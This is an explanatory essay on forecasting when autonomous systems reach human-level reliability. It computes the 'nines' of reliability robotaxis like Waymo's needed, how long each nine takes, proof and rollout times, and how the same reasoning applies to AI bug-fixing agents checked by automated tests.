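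A forecaster predicting robotaxi deployment might mean the first driverless service open to the public, service in ten cities, or broad deployment. Waymo has reached the first two. *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (CleanTechnica, 1 September 2026) reported that the service covered only part of each city where it operated.

### Counting the nines

Take an illustrative car that completes 90% of its 10-mile trips without a failure. If f is the chance of a failure in any one mile, and miles are independent, then (1 − f)^10 = 0.9. That makes f about 0.0105, or one failure every 95 miles. If the service has to match a human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, the gap is

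N = log10(500,000 / 95) ≈ 3.7 nines

The 500,000-mile figure is still about right for police-reported crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or one every 533,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a developer needs the rate for a single car. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, counts 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, or one every 301,000 miles. Its own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million.

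The table shows how the gap changes with the kind of failure. The serious-injury rate is Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates, excluding freeways.

| Human rate to match | Miles per event | Nines from one failure in 95 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in any crash, reported or not | 141,000 | 3.2 |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 301,000 | 3.5 |
| Police-reported crash | 533,000 | 3.7 |
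| Vehicle in a crash with a serious injury or death | 4.8 million | 4.7 |
| Death | 84 million | 5.9 |

Disagreement about the crash rate matters little, because even a fourfold difference is only 0.6 of a nine of reliability, whereas measuring deaths instead of crashes adds more than two nines.

The demonstration's failure rate and the target rate also have to count the same kind of event. Most mistakes by a test car would not end in a crash. If one in ten would, the gap shrinks from 3.7 nines to 2.7. Waymo's test cars had a disengagement about every 12,000 miles up to November 2019, which appears 1.6 nines short of the human crash rate, yet Waymo opened its driverless service to the public within a year.

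Trusting a short demonstration can cause the opposite error. One clean 10-mile ride shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails no more than about once every four miles. The gap could then be 1.4 nines wider than for the car in the example, whose 90% success rate would take dozens of trips to establish.

### How long a nine takes

The time needed to gain each nine, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, is the weakest number in the calculation. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy recalled two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, or 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Other figures need converting to time per nine. If a failure rate changes by a factor of exp(β) each month, with β negative, a nine takes ln(10) / −β months. Pan and colleagues estimated β from the disengagement reports of four companies.

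METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, doubles about every 20 months. A time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a set success rate. If failures come at a steady rate, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate, so cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest disengagement rate of any company testing in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019.

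| What improved | Source | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Pony AI's disengagement rate, 2017 to 2019 | Pan and colleagues | 1.3 |
| Tesla's system, as Karpathy remembers it | Patel | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Cruise's disengagement rate, 2017 to 2019 | Pan and colleagues | 2.7 |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | METR | 5.5 |
| Lowest disengagement rate in California, 2016 to 2019 | *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* | 7 |
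| Waymo's disengagement rate, 2017 to 2019 | Pan and colleagues | 9, but possibly no improvement |
| Zoox's disengagement rate, 2017 to 2019 | Pan and colleagues | No improvement |

The example uses 1.5 years per nine of reliability, with a range of 1 to 3, which is optimistic compared with most of this table. At seven years per nine, the car would need 26 years to match human drivers, but Waymo took far less time. Disengagement rates probably understate progress at the leading companies, because those companies can move to harder routes as their cars improve.

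At 1.5 years a nine, 3.7 nines take about 5.6 years. The range is 3.7 to 11 years.

### Proof, approval and capacity

A fleet would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes less than once every 500,000 miles. A test fleet driving 10,000 miles a week would need nearly three years to drive that far, and a fleet ten times larger would need about 15 weeks.

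A car that only just meets the standard has a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 1.5 million miles without a crash. A car ten times safer has a 74% chance. The developer must therefore either make the car roughly ten times safer than the standard or run a much longer test that allows a few crashes.

Permit applications, mapping and depot construction can overlap with testing. The last part of the proof can't begin until the software is nearly final.

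Waymo takes about a year to build capacity in one more city. Waymo (2025) announced its Dallas service in July 2025 and opened it to everyone 13 months later. The company can prepare several cities at once, so adding nine cities can take less than nine years. But it took Waymo 5.4 years to go from its first public driverless service to its tenth metropolitan area, even counting areas open only to invited riders.

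The chance that a developer closes matters most when forecasting one company's deployment. When forecasting the first deployment by any company, a closure can be ignored if a rival is close behind. Otherwise, starting again can add years, as it did for Volkswagen after it left Argo. If a venture has a 40% chance of closing before deployment and its successor loses four years, the average delay is 1.6 years, though the actual delay would be either zero or four years.

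### The example against Waymo's dates

The table puts the parts together for the illustrative car. Except for the reliability row, the figures are guesses.

| Years | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: 3.7 nines at 1, 1.5 or 3 years each | 3.7 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| Proof and approval that can't overlap | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A closure and restart | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Demonstration to first public service | 4.2 | 6.6 | 17.2 |
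| Nine more cities | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Demonstration to tenth city | 6.2 | 10.6 | 23.2 |

The fast and slow columns are more extreme than a forecaster's likely range, because everything rarely goes well or badly at once. But the range between them shouldn't be narrowed too much, because slow engineering also makes a closure more likely.

If we count from Karpathy's ride in about 2014, the middle column puts the first public service in late 2020 or 2021 and the tenth city around 2025. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). It reached its tenth city between February and October 2026, depending on how one counts. The estimate is close for the first date and one to two years early for the second.

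That is weaker support than it seems, because the guesses in the middle column were made with knowledge of Waymo's history. Nobody outside the company knows how often its car failed in 2014, and Karpathy was unsure of the year. The starting point could also be October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a Waymo car with no driver and a top speed of 25 mph. The first service came exactly five years later.

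The end point is just as hard to date. In 2020, before October, 5% to 10% of Waymo's rides were driverless, for selected riders who had signed confidentiality agreements. Waymo also launched in sunny suburbs. An easy operational design domain lowers the failure rate immediately, so a developer can open sooner and gain the remaining nines of reliability later, as it adds freeways and harder cities.

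The date of broad deployment is much harder to estimate. The number of people living in Waymo's service areas grew almost sevenfold between February 2024 and October 2026. If it kept multiplying at the same pace, it would reach half of all Americans in about four years. If Waymo instead kept adding 3.6 million people a year, its average over the period, reaching half would take about 44 years. By this stage the timing depends heavily on demand, fares and how many cars Waymo can afford to run, as well as on the car's reliability.

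### A software task that tests can check

Suppose an AI agent fixes bugs, and 90% of its fixes are right. The company wants no more than one bad fix in 1,000 to reach its users. If the company doesn't check the fixes, the agent has to improve from 90% to 99.9%. That is two more nines, or three years at 1.5 years per nine.

Automated tests close much of it. Let e be the share of fixes that are wrong and c the share of wrong fixes that the tests catch. The agent tries again whenever a test fails, and for simplicity the tests never reject a good fix. The share of accepted fixes that are wrong is then

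e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c)

If 10% of proposed fixes are wrong (e) and the tests catch 95% of those (c), about one accepted fix in 180 is wrong. That leaves the company 0.7 of a nine short of its target, a gap that would take 1.1 years to close. If the tests caught 99% of wrong fixes, the company would already be almost at its target.

The estimate is very different for faults that the tests miss. Suppose one fix in 1,000 opens a security hole that no test detects, and the company will accept only one such hole per million fixes.

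| | Robotaxi | Bugs that tests mostly catch | Security holes that tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nines still needed | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Years, at 1.5 per nine | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Clean record needed as proof | 1.5 million miles | 3,000 fixes | 3 million fixes |
| Approval | State permits | The company's own decision | The company's own decision, perhaps with its insurer |
| Capacity | Cars and depots, city by city | Computing, and people for the work that follows | The same |

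For ordinary bugs, nearly every term is smaller. Agents that make 100 fixes a day would produce the 3,000 fixes in a month, although the company would have to wait longer for hidden faults to appear. If the agent's developer closed, the company could switch to another model without building a new fleet. For security holes, the reliability and proof terms are large again. At 100 a day, 3 million fixes would take 82 years, so the company couldn't wait for a clean record and would need better ways to detect holes.

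The figure of 1.5 years per nine comes from driving. By the same conversion as for Tesla, the seven-month doubling time for software tasks is 1.9 years per nine, and progress since 2024 has been faster. But that trend is for a 50% success rate, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes no higher than 80%, so the trend may be of little use for estimating the work of getting from 99% to 99.9%. METR (2026) also warns that its trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

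### Measuring reliability in AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt so far to track agents' reliability over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each model on every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

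The agents' overall reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months, rising moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The agents became better at judging how likely they were to be right and broke fewer rules, but they still often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next.

We can't get the missing years per nine from the reliability score, because Rabanser and colleagues designed it to be separate from accuracy. Their consistency measure scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1. The reliability score can therefore stay flat while the failure rate falls.

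The tests are also too small to measure many nines of reliability. Even if a model passed all 825 attempts at the general tasks, and the attempts were independent, the result would rule out only failure rates above about one in 275. That is roughly two and a half nines, and the customer-service tasks could show fewer than two. Repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent, so the number of nines the tests can show is lower still.

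Records from actual use would be better, but Pan and colleagues found no public log that tracks both agents' failures and how much work they did over time. Driving has such records because California requires them. Most of the evidence on how long it takes to add a nine of reliability therefore comes from self-driving, and most of the evidence on what happens afterwards comes from Waymo.

A new method could also make past rates of improvement irrelevant. It might add several nines of reliability at once, or lose some if it replaces a system the developer understands. Forecasters can allow for this by revising their estimates as data arrive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) tried this with 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. It fitted models that predict future failures from past ones, then improved the predictions by correcting for the errors in earlier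 ones.

The forecast for the illustrative car can be checked after one year. At 1.5 years per nine, the car should improve from 95 miles between failures to about 440. If it reaches only 200, each nine is taking about three years, and the car needs roughly 10.5 more years instead of 4.6. At 200 miles between failures, a fleet driving 10,000 miles a week would have about 50 failures a week, enough to measure the rate. Near the human crash rate, the same fleet would have about one a year, so the forecast is hardest to check when the car is almost ready.
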